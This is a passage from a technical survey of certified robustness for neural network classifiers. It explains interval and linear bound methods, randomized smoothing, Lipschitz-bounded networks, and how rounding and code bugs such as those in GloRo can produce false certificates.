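Experiments across several datasets and architectures support this explanation, but the problem is not easy to fix. When Jovanović and colleagues modified existing bounds to improve one property, they often made another worse. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead keeps the tight bounds and smooths the loss, which removes the jumps that gradient descent cannot handle. The most successful recent methods have mostly kept interval bounds and made them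 less conservative in other ways.

### Smaller boxes

One such method, SABR, computes intervals over only a small part of the perturbation ball. It runs an attack to find a point where the network does badly, then propagates intervals from a small box that contains this point and lies inside the ball.

In the example with radius 0.4, suppose the attack finds (0.4, 0.4) and the small box has a quarter of the full radius. SABR moves the box's centre to (0.3, 0.3) to keep the box inside the ball, so each input ranges from 0.2 to 0.4. The first neuron then outputs between 0.4 and 0.8, and the second outputs 0. The lower bound on the margin is 0.2, the true minimum, whereas intervals over the whole ball gave −0.6.

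This bound no longer covers the whole ball, so it proves nothing about the opposite corner. That is acceptable during training because a complete verifier later checks the finished network on the full ball. A bad approximation in training can make the network hard to certify, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

Other methods mix the low and high stand-ins directly. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average,

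(1 − α) × (loss at the attacked point) + α × (interval upper limit on the loss),

where α is between 0 and 1. In the example, α = 0.5 gives about 0.82. TAPS splits the network in two, using intervals for the earlier layers and an attack for the later ones, so that the attack's optimism offsets some of the intervals' pessimism. De Palma calls a loss "expressive" if adjusting α moves it continuously between the adversarial loss and the bound-based loss.

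The best value of α can be small. Melis and colleagues tried eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. As α fell, ordinary accuracy rose steadily, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply once the interval part became too weak to keep the network verifiable. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares methods over a range of such settings and finds that the best method depends on how much weight the user gives to ordinary accuracy.

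Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the new network learns to imitate. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the new network imitates the teacher's internal features. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, it imitates the class probabilities the teacher gives the clean image, even when its own input is an attacked image. AD-CERT also trains the new network on intervals, which makes it verifiable even though the teacher is not.

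### What certified training costs

The table compares AD-CERT networks with their adversarially trained teachers, which have the same architecture. All radii are in the maximum norm.

| Data and radius | Teacher, ordinary accuracy | AD-CERT, ordinary accuracy | AD-CERT, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
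| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the AD-CERT network's ordinary accuracy is almost 20 percentage points lower than its teacher's, and the teacher had already lost some accuracy by being trained to resist attacks. A better verifier could raise the network's certified accuracy by at most about one point, because the network classifies only 36.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack and the verifier already proves 35.8%. Any large improvement has to come from training a better network.

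Newer methods improve considerably on plain IBP at small radii but only slightly at large ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues list IBP at 67.5% ordinary and 56.0% certified accuracy, well below the figures in the table. At 8/255, IBP reaches 35.3% certified accuracy, half a percentage point below AD-CERT. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at that radius.

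Larger problems remain difficult. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's networks averaged 28.6% ordinary accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy at 1/255.

The result is an ordinary network, so a prediction takes one pass through it. Computing intervals for a certificate takes roughly twice the arithmetic of a prediction. However, fewer images can be certified with intervals than with a complete verifier, and the certified accuracies above come from branch and bound, which De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image.

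### Randomized smoothing: certifying a vote

Randomized smoothing treats the network, called the base classifier, as a black box and builds a smoothed classifier from it. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of the input x.

Suppose the base classifier returns class A for a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier returns A for every input within Euclidean distance

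R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, so a vote of 84% certifies a radius of about one σ. If we also know an upper limit q on the share of every other class, the radius becomes (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is at least as large.

The proof considers the worst base classifier that could have produced this vote. When x moves a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Of all the base classifiers with this vote, the one whose vote for A falls fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Its new vote is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Without more information, a flat boundary cannot be ruled out, so no formula can certify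 a larger radius.

For the example network, the Euclidean distance from the origin to the boundary is 1/√2, about 0.707, because the class changes where x1 + x2 reaches 1 or −1. Take σ = 0.5. The sum x1 + x2 of a noisy copy then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 = 0.707, and the network answers A when the sum is between −1 and 1. This happens with probability 0.843. The certified radius is

0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.843) ≈ 0.503.

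The certificate falls short of 0.707 because it uses only the vote. A network with a single flat boundary 0.503 from the origin would give the same vote of 0.843, so the formula cannot certify a larger radius.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. The two are nearly the same in this example, since the smoothed classifier changes its answer at a distance of about 0.704, but they can differ greatly. If the original network had a tiny pocket of class B next to the origin, its robust radius would be close to zero, while the vote and the certificate would hardly change.

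The radius also depends on σ. At σ = 1, the noise often pushes the input across the decision boundary, so the vote falls to 0.52 and the radius is 0.05. At σ = 0.25, the vote is 0.995 and the radius is 0.65. Less noise seems better here, but sampling limits the radius that can be certified.

### Estimating the vote

For a real network, nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from random samples:

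1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the input and pick the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the base classifier assigns to the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for the true share, chosen so that the limit is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate class with the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

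The second step needs new copies because a class that won by luck in the first step would get too high a share if it were measured on the same copies.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) describes 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001 as the usual choices in the literature, where the confidence limit often comes from the Clopper–Pearson method for estimating a proportion. The paper also shows that rounding errors can invalidate the guarantee, which assumes exact arithmetic.

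If 84,270 of the 100,000 copies in the example go to class A, the lower limit is about 0.839 and the certified radius drops from 0.503 to about 0.495. The loss is small here, but it grows when the vote is nearly unanimous. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.1, the exact vote in the example would give a radius of about 0.70, but 100,000 samples can certify only 0.38. To certify a large radius, we need either more noise or many more samples.

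### What smoothing costs

More noise lowers ordinary accuracy because the base classifier has to recognise noisier images. Networks trained only on clean photographs do this badly, so Cohen and colleagues added the same noise to the training images. On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. The best certified accuracy was 37% at a Euclidean radius of 1.0 and 12% at a radius of 3.0.

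Certification is slow. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 passes through a ResNet-50, a common image network, took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. Using 10,000 copies cut the abstention rate to 1%.

These timings are from 2019, and newer graphics cards shorten each pass but do not reduce the number of passes. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still describe the amount of computation, which grows in proportion to the number of noisy copies, as one of two drawbacks that strongly hinder the use of smoothing. The other is that the guarantee is only probabilistic. However, smoothing makes no assumptions about the architecture and works with networks of any size.

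### Lipschitz-bounded networks: dividing the margin by a constant

Brau and colleagues also explain how smoothing relates to Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d. If p(x) is the vote for class A at input x, then the score Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier. The score is 0 when the vote is one half, so the input must move by at least σ × Φ⁻¹(p(x)) before the score can reach 0. This distance is Cohen and colleagues' radius.

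Lipschitz-bounded networks apply the same reasoning to the network's own scores, without any noise. If the margin at x is m(x) and the margin has Lipschitz constant L, then the prediction cannot change within a distance of

m(x) / L.

For the linear classifier in the first section, L is the length of w, and this formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of class scores as L, instead of that of the margin. In the Euclidean norm, they divide the margin by √2 × L, because the winning score can fall while the runner-up rises.

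A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant L is small. Brau and colleagues show that an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but an adversarial change with a Euclidean length of about 0.07 reduced it to zero. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is hard, so researchers usually bound it by multiplying the constants of its layers. For a layer of weighted sums, the constant is the operator norm, the most the layer can stretch any vector. A ReLU has constant 1, since it never moves two numbers further apart.

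The first layer of the example network computes x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2. It stretches the vector (1, 1), which has length √2, to (2, −2), which has length 2√2, so its norm is 2. The last layer subtracts both hidden outputs from 1, and its norm is √2, or about 1.41. The product is

L = 2 × 1 × 1.41 ≈ 2.83,

and the certified radius is 1 / 2.83 ≈ 0.354, half the true distance of 0.707.

The factor of two arises because the layers' worst cases cannot occur together. The first layer stretches most when its two outputs move in opposite directions, and the ReLUs then block one of them. The last layer stretches most when both hidden outputs rise together, which never happens in this network. The true Lipschitz constant of the margin is only 1.41, and using it would give the exact radius. In deep networks every layer can add such slack, so the product is usually far too large for an ordinarily trained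 network.

### Training for a small constant

GloRo (short for "globally robust"), which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published at ICML in 2021, makes the layer-by-layer bound part of training. For each pair of classes, it bounds how fast the difference between their scores can change. This bound is the product of the norms of all layers but the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of weights in the last layer. An input is certified at radius ε if the winning score beats every other score by more than ε times the bound for that pair. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes this certificate in detail and reports flaws in the published GloRo code.

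During training, GloRo adds an artificial class whose score is the second-highest class score plus the most an attacker could gain within the radius. If the artificial class has the highest score, the input has no certificate. The network trains with ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes, so it learns both to be accurate and to have certificates.

In the example, we can give class A the score m and class B the score 0. At a Euclidean radius of 0.3, the artificial class scores 0.3 × 2.83 = 0.85 at the origin. Class A scores higher, at 1, so the origin is certified. At a radius of 0.4, the artificial class scores 1.13, which is higher than class A's score. The network is robust at that radius, but the bound is too loose to prove it, and training would adjust the weights until the bound could.

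Other methods fix the constant at 1 in every layer. Simply rescaling a trained network doesn't help. If we divide the example network's margin by 2.83, the bound on L becomes 1, but the margin at the origin becomes 0.354 and the certified radius is unchanged. The network has to learn large margins while the constraint is in force. Brau and colleagues group the methods by where they impose it:

- **In the loss.** A penalty pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. Since this is only a penalty, the matrix ends up close to orthogonal but not exactly so.
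- **In the formula for the weights.** The network learns free parameters and converts them into weights that always satisfy the constraint. For two-by-two matrices, one such formula always produces a rotation, and training only chooses the angle.
- **In the training step.** The weights start out orthogonal, and every update moves them along the set of orthogonal matrices without leaving it.

Plain ReLU layers work poorly in such networks because, with every layer's norm held to 1, they cannot represent the absolute value function without reducing its slope. This limitation applies to the example, whose margin is exactly 1 − |x1 + x2|. An activation called GroupSort avoids the problem by sorting the neurons' values within small groups instead of setting negative values to zero.

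Suppose the first layer computes s = (x1 + x2)/2 and −s, and so has norm 1. GroupSort puts the larger value first and outputs |s| and −|s|. The last layer computes 1 − |s| + (−|s|), which equals 1 − |x1 + x2|, the same margin as before. Its norm is √2, so the product is 1.41 and the certified radius is 0.707, exactly the true distance. The function has not changed, but the product of the layer norms now equals its Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues report that ReLU networks can also have this ability if they use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

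### What Lipschitz bounds cost

Certifying an input takes one forward pass, because that pass computes the margin and the Lipschitz constant is the same for every input. Some designs make the pass slower. Certain convolutional layers each need a Fourier transform and its inverse, and others recompute part of the constraint for each input. Training also takes longer if every step has to convert the free parameters into weights.

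Lipschitz-bounded networks can lose as much ordinary accuracy as networks built with certified training. SortNet, which has Lipschitz constant 1 and is designed for the maximum norm, reaches 54.8% ordinary accuracy and 40.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, according to figures collected by Melis and colleagues. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, it reaches 25.7% and 18.2%. For the Euclidean norm, which most Lipschitz-bounded networks use, Brau and colleagues report that training on extra images from a generative model raises certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. One study they cite found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5%, so further gains soon require very large amounts of data.

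The approach also excludes some popular architectures. Attention layers, the core of the transformer networks behind modern language models, multiply the input by itself, so no single constant limits how fast their output can change. Researchers have built substitutes that do have such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

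## Which ideas did the two communities share or discover separately?

The zonotope, from formal methods, and Wong and Kolter's relaxation, from machine learning, put the same band around a ReLU. Both prove a margin of at least 0.2 for the example network at radius 0.4, and they also agree on larger networks. Researchers arrived at the band from three different starting points at about the same time.

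Wong and Kolter used duality, which replaces a minimisation problem with another whose every solution gives a lower limit on the original minimum. Fast-Lin, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published at ICML in 2018, bounds each ReLU between two parallel lines and carries these bounds through the layers. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) notes that the two methods optimise the same objective. Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). DeepZ is a form of abstract interpretation, a formal methods technique, but the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) notes that DeepZ and Fast-Lin use very different techniques but are equally precise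 on fully connected ReLU networks.

### Lines around a ReLU

All these methods rely on linear relaxation, which replaces the bent graph of a ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. For a ReLU that could be in either state, with z between l and u as before, the smallest convex region that contains the graph is a triangle with three sides:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) credits this triangle relaxation to Rüdiger Ehlers, who published it in 2017 at ATVA, a verification conference. An optimiser can use the triangle directly, but it must solve a separate problem for each bound on each neuron, and a practical network can have millions of neurons.

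Faster methods keep only one of the two lower lines for each ReLU. Singh and colleagues explain that keeping both would give a later neuron that adds up 20 ReLU outputs 2^20, or about a million, ways to combine them. Keeping one line per ReLU leaves a single combination.

The lower bound a ≥ λz is valid for any λ between 0 and 1. Fast-Lin and DeepZ set λ to the slope of the upper line. The later methods CROWN and DeepPoly set λ to 0 or 1, whichever encloses the smaller area. For a neuron with l = −0.8 and u = 0.2, the upper line is a ≤ 0.2z + 0.16. The parallel lower line allows outputs down to −0.16, which a ReLU never produces, and the area between the two lines is 0.16. With λ = 0, the output cannot go below 0 and the area shrinks to 0.10. The triangle relaxation has an area of 0.08.

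### CROWN and DeepPoly

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, presented CROWN at NeurIPS in December 2018. Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly at POPL the following month. Both start from the output and replace each neuron with its lines, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. For the example network at radius 0.4, this works as follows:

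1. The margin is m = 1 − a1 − a2. Both outputs carry a minus sign, so a lower limit on m needs the upper lines.
2. Both z1 and z2 lie between −0.8 and 0.8, so a1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 0.4 and a2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 0.4.
3. Substituting these gives m ≥ 0.2 − 0.5·(z1 + z2).
4. Since z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = −x1 − x2, the bracket is zero and m ≥ 0.2.

No step splits the problem into cases. Interval arithmetic, which already puts in numbers at the second step, gets only −0.6.

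The two papers describe this calculation in different words:

| | CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| Lines around a ReLU | linear bounds on the activation function | polyhedral constraints in an abstract domain |
| Working back to the inputs | unwrapping the activation functions | backsubstitution |
| What the user gets | a certified lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion | a proof for a given region, or a failure to verify |
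| Lower slope when u = −l | 1 | 0 |

The computation the two methods require also scales the same way. Zhang and colleagues give it as proportional to L²n³ for L layers of n neurons. Singh and colleagues give n²L per neuron, which is L²n³ for all nL neurons.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* calls CROWN and DeepPoly "mathematically identical". For ReLU networks that is true except when u = −l, where the two areas are equal. In that case DeepPoly uses slope 0 and CROWN uses slope 1. Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly on a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1, in which both first-layer ReLUs are ties. DeepPoly proves that the winning score leads by at least 1, while CROWN's lower bound on the lead is −1, which is too weak to prove that the score wins. Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, though, and slope 1 could do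 better on a different network. The methods also differ for smooth activations such as tanh, where CROWN searches for a tangent line and DeepPoly takes its slope directly from the ends of the curve.

Zhang and colleagues measured the average certified radius, which was 19–26% larger than Fast-Lin's on large ReLU networks and took less than about twice as long to compute. Their method handles every norm from L1 to the maximum norm. Singh and colleagues instead counted how many images they could prove robust at a fixed radius, on networks with up to 88,500 hidden neurons. To prove robustness to rotation, they divided the range of angles into small pieces, computed an interval for every pixel over each piece, and ran DeepPoly on each resulting region.

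Given their dates, CROWN and DeepPoly were probably developed independently, as the same next step from a shared starting point. Each team knew the other community's earlier work. Zhang and colleagues discuss a verifier that uses zonotopes, and Singh and colleagues compare DeepPoly with Fast-Lin, but neither team used the other's new method as a baseline. Both names are still in use. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used certifiers based on abstract interpretation, and the verifier α,β-CROWN builds on CROWN.

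### A limit that both communities reached

Salman and colleagues, who included CROWN's first author Huan Zhang, showed that all these methods belong to one scheme. Each method encloses every activation separately in a convex region and then looks for the worst output. Ehlers's triangle is the smallest such region for a ReLU. Salman and colleagues also proved that the dual methods cannot give tighter bounds than the triangle.

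They then used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the triangle version exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The certified radii were only slightly larger than Wong and Kolter's, while the distances at which a strong attack succeeded were 1.5 to 5 times larger. Choosing better lines for one neuron at a time could therefore close little of the gap. *SoK* adds that errors build up with depth, so linear relaxation alone cannot certify useful robustness for networks with more than about ten layers.

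One way past the limit is to relax several neurons together. Another is to split the query into cases, as formal-methods verifiers already did.

### Branch and bound on graphics processors

At NeurIPS in 2018, Rudy Bunel and colleagues presented branch and bound as a common framework for existing verifiers, including those built on SMT solvers. They described Reluplex and the optimisation-based methods in terms that a machine-learning audience could use. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, ICLR 2019) makes a similar connection by combining fast approximate bounds with mixed-integer programming.

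Linear bounds suit branch and bound because computing them is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. But the last step of bound propagation takes the worst point in the whole input region, ignoring the constraints that branching adds.

The example network shows the problem. At radius 0.4, in the case z1 ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs z1 and the second outputs at least 0, so the margin m is at most 1 − z1. Over the whole square, z1 can be as low as −0.8, which gives an upper bound of 1.8, although no point with z1 ≥ 0 has a margin above 1.

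β-CROWN, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, brings the constraint back by adding a multiple of it. Since z1 ≥ 0, m is also at most 1 − z1 + β·z1 for any β that is not negative. With β = 1, the limit is exactly 1. The program finds good values of β by gradient steps, the same kind of calculation that trains networks. A related method, α-CROWN, uses gradient steps to choose the lower slope λ of each ReLU, which CROWN and DeepPoly had fixed at 0 or 1.

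These ideas have since returned to the formal-methods side. In the team descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected for the 2025 competition, the developers of the star-set verifier nnenum report adding bounds similar to those of DeepPoly and CROWN. α,β-CROWN, in turn, uses cutting planes, extra linear constraints that mixed-integer optimisers have long used to tighten relaxations.

### Clause learning

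NeuralSAT, presented at CAV in 2025, takes its search method from SAT solvers, which look for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. It represents the state of each ReLU as one of these values, true for active and false for inactive. After each choice of value, a bounding method checks whether a counterexample is still possible. If not, the solver identifies the choices responsible and records a clause, a rule that forbids that combination in the rest of the search.

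In the example network, z2 = −z1, so both ReLUs can be active only where z1 = z2 = 0, and the margin there is 1. The solver can therefore record the clause "not both active". Whenever it later makes the first ReLU active, this clause forces the second to be inactive without another split. This saves almost nothing with two neurons, but in a large network one clause can rule out many cases.

Reluplex already used conflicts to decide how far to backtrack. NeuralSAT combines the clause learning of modern solvers with bounds computed on graphics processors. Its developers say it needs no parameter tuning.

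### Abstract interpretation as a training method

In *AI2* (2018), Gehr, Mirman and colleagues used abstract interpretation to verify trained networks. At ICML the same year, Mirman and colleagues used it for certified training in DiffAI, which trains a network on the worst output in the region that abstract interpretation computes. Singh and colleagues explain that DiffAI's zonotope calculations can run on graphics processors because they treat the neurons in a layer independently.

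Salman and colleagues list both DiffAI and work by Sven Gowal and colleagues as sources of interval bound propagation. The most successful family of certified training methods therefore has roots in both program analysis and machine learning.

Singh and colleagues wrongly expected that training with DeepPoly's more precise bounds would produce more robust networks than training with DiffAI's. In a comparison by Jovanović and colleagues, networks trained with CROWN's bounds had fewer certified images than networks trained with plain intervals.

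Robust training has also spread to formal-methods tools. CORA, the zonotope verifier from Munich, can train networks by propagating batches of zonotopes on a graphics processor.

### Properties as training objectives

Researchers can also turn a logical property into a loss function and train on it. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the weakest form of property-based training, because a low loss does not prove the property. Suppose the margin m must stay positive throughout the ball. A simple loss is max(0, −m), which is zero wherever m is not negative. The requirement that m stay positive throughout the ball is harder to express as a loss, because training can evaluate only a few points. In the example network at radius 0.6, an attack that stops at (0.3, 0.3) gives a margin of 0.4 and a loss of zero, even though the corner (0.6, 0.6) is a counterexample.

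The property used in training may also differ from the one the verifier checks. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a CAV 2022 case study by Marco Casadio and colleagues that found such discrepancies even in simple robustness properties. At radius 0.4, the example network's margin falls from 1 to 0.2 but never reaches zero. The network is therefore robust if robustness means that the class stays the same, but not if it means that the output moves by at most 0.5. A developer who trains for one definition and verifies the other could misjudge the result either way.

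### Researchers who publish on both sides

The ETH Zurich group behind DeepPoly is the clearest example of overlap between the two communities. Gagandeep Singh, Timon Gehr, Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev published together at NeurIPS in 2018 and at POPL and ICLR in 2019. Gehr and Vechev also co-wrote DL2, a 2019 ICML paper on turning logical constraints into training losses.

Other researchers have worked in both communities. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard published an exact verifier for networks with binary weights at NeurIPS and a paper on rounding errors in verifiers at a static-analysis conference. Clark Barrett, a co-author of *Reluplex*, has published on networks with low-precision weights at both TACAS and AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence. Huan Zhang, who led the CROWN paper as a doctoral student, now advises the α,β-CROWN team, which competes at an event held alongside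 CAV.

These examples are evidence that the two communities were not isolated from each other, at least in the mathematics of bounds. They don't show how common it is for researchers to work in both. Several of the main transfers came from a few groups, and most authors in either community may never have submitted to the other's conferences.

### What has not transferred

Far fewer ideas have passed between the two communities about how to state properties and connect proofs to working software, the area that concerns Cordeiro and colleagues. Formal-methods researchers expect a specification to have a precise meaning, called its semantics, so that everyone can tell what a proof has established. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that neural network verification falls short of this standard even within its own field.

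Most verifiers read the network from a file in a format called ONNX and the property from a file in VNN-LIB. In early 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues listed several faults in this arrangement:

- VNN-LIB had no formal definition of its syntax or its meaning. ONNX also lacked a formal semantics, and its documentation described convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence with no formula.
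- Local robustness takes one line of mathematics, but for a single small image the VNN-LIB file runs to a couple of thousand lines, because it lists every pixel separately.
- Users must negate the property by hand, since the file describes a counterexample and not the property itself.
- A file could refer to only one network and could not mention hidden neurons or load a data set.

The 2026 version of the format removed part of the last fault, since it can express properties of two copies of a network.

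A second problem is what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. A network works on lists of numbers, while the program around it deals with speeds, distances or photographs. To prove something about the whole program, a developer has to show that the network satisfies its property, that the property keeps its intended meaning when the network's inputs and outputs are converted, and that the rest of the program is correct if the network satisfies the property. Network verifiers handle only the first step.

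The second step can go wrong when images are rescaled. Developers often subtract an average from each pixel and divide by a constant before passing an image to the network. Dividing by 0.25 makes every change to the photograph four times larger, so a proof at radius 8/255 on the network's input covers a change of only 2/255 to the photograph. The proof is correct, but a developer who overlooks the rescaling would claim a radius four times too large.

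The gap can also produce false alarms. If a program encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the usual query lets the input take any value in between. The verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which the program can never send to the network.

Two prototypes address parts of this. CAISAR offers a higher-level language and translates it for many existing verifiers. Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers, but from a single specification it can produce verifier queries, a training loss, and a statement for Agda, a proof assistant in which a developer can reason about the surrounding program.

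Cordeiro and colleagues compare tools on five features: rigorous semantics, support for the embedding gap, support for the gap between the verified model and the code that runs, proof certificates, and support for training. No existing tool has all five. Vehicle has three, Marabou has two, and α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, has none.

The scores need some caution because the authors, who include developers of Vehicle, CAISAR and Marabou, chose features that they had worked on. α,β-CROWN has a blank under "training" because it lacks a way to move an arbitrary property between training and verification without restating it by hand, although CROWN-style bounds have served as training objectives for years.

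Machine-learning researchers have had little reason to build a general specification language. Local robustness is the same short formula for every image, so they can write it directly into the training code, and a specification language would not improve their results on their usual benchmarks. A developer with a list of requirements, such as the ten properties for the aircraft networks, has more use for one, because each requirement would need its own training loss and verifier query.

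## What does "sound" mean on each side, and have the guarantees held up?

A clear specification defines what a proof must show, but the guarantee can still be false if something goes wrong between the mathematics and the running network. The formal methods and machine learning communities both call their methods sound, but the word can refer to four different claims, and researchers have found cases on both sides where one of those claims failed.

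### Four claims that share one word

| Claim | What it covers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem | The method is right if every number is exact | The proof has a gap |
| The program | The code computes what the theorem requires | A bug makes a Lipschitz constant too small |
| The checker's arithmetic | Rounding inside the checking program never produces a false "holds" | The program rounds a radius up, past the decision boundary |
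| The deployed network | The network gives the promised class on the machine that runs it | Two processors add the same numbers in different orders and get different sums |

The last two claims matter because computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits and so rounds the result of almost every operation. Single precision (32 bits) keeps about 7 decimal digits, and double precision (64 bits) keeps about 16.

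The example network from the earlier sections, whose margin at the origin is 1, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose someone changes the last step so that the network adds 16,777,216 to the margin and then subtracts it. In exact arithmetic the margin stays the same, so the proof that the network is robust at radius 0.4 remains correct. But in single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so the computed margin at the origin is 0 and the network answers B, though in double precision it answers A.

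Both communities nearly always claim that their methods are sound in theory. Formal-methods researchers who build on bound propagation often claim that the checker's arithmetic is sound too. DeepZ and DeepPoly, for example, account for their own rounding errors, so their computed bounds still contain the exact value. The soundness of verifiers that pass subproblems to a commercial optimiser depends on how that optimiser rounds. Machine learning researchers usually prove the guarantee on paper and then compute the certificate in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Voráček and Hein observe that the common certification methods all assume unlimited precision, although some implementations correct for rounding.

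Few researchers on either side claim anything about the deployed network. Most verifiers and certificates treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it in finite-precision arithmetic.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Randomized smoothing's guarantees need another qualification, because the method may overestimate the vote for each input, usually with a probability of at most 0.001. Certifying 500 inputs therefore allows up to 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 expected errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is up to 39%.

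Researchers could instead limit the chance of any error in the whole set to 0.001 by allowing each of the 500 inputs an error rate of only 0.000002. This reduces the certified radius only slightly. For the example network, which had 84,270 votes out of 100,000, the radius falls from about 0.495 at the usual error rate to about 0.492 at the stricter one.

An estimate that is too high does not always give a false certificate, because the formula assumes the worst base classifier that fits the vote. The smoothed version of the example network keeps its answer up to a distance of 0.704. A false certificate would need an estimate above 0.92, but the true share of votes is 0.843, and an error that large is practically impossible with 100,000 samples. The expected number of false certificates is therefore at most 0.5 and may be much lower.

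The 0.001 covers only bad luck in sampling, not bugs or rounding. The certificate also holds only for an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, so a user who runs 100 copies can occasionally get a different class by chance.

### Bugs in the program

The clearest case of a faulty program comes from GloRo, the Lipschitz-based training method. Tobler and colleagues (CAV 2025) examined its published code and found three ways to make it issue false certificates.

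One of them relies on changing the weights without changing the outputs. If we halve all the weights in the example network's first layer and double those in its last layer, the outputs stay the same, because halving a ReLU's input halves its output. The norms of the two layers change from 2 and 1.41 to 1 and 2.83, but their product, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, is still 2.83.

Tobler and colleagues trained a network on the MNIST digits without robustness training, and it reached 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. The GloRo code mishandled the small weights and computed Lipschitz constants that were far too low. It reported a verified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images it had certified,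 so the true figure was at most about 13%.

The weights had been rescaled deliberately to trigger the bug. Anyone who publishes a network could do the same and advertise robustness the network doesn't have. An attacker who controls only the starting weights could also exploit the bug, even if someone else then trains the network for robustness.

The other two flaws are simpler. First, the code certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at any radius, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary. A gradient search found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Second, if the weights were tiny, rounding could turn the Lipschitz constant into 0, which made every certified radius infinite.

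Another flaw in the GloRo code was that it estimated the norm of each layer by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, while the certificate needs an upper bound. If the algorithm stopped at 1.9 for the example network's first layer, whose norm is 2, the certified radius would rise from 0.354 to 0.372. That certificate would still be true, because the product of the norms is twice the network's real Lipschitz constant, but this is not guaranteed in general. Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with a method that approaches the norm from above, in a certifier whose code they proved correct.

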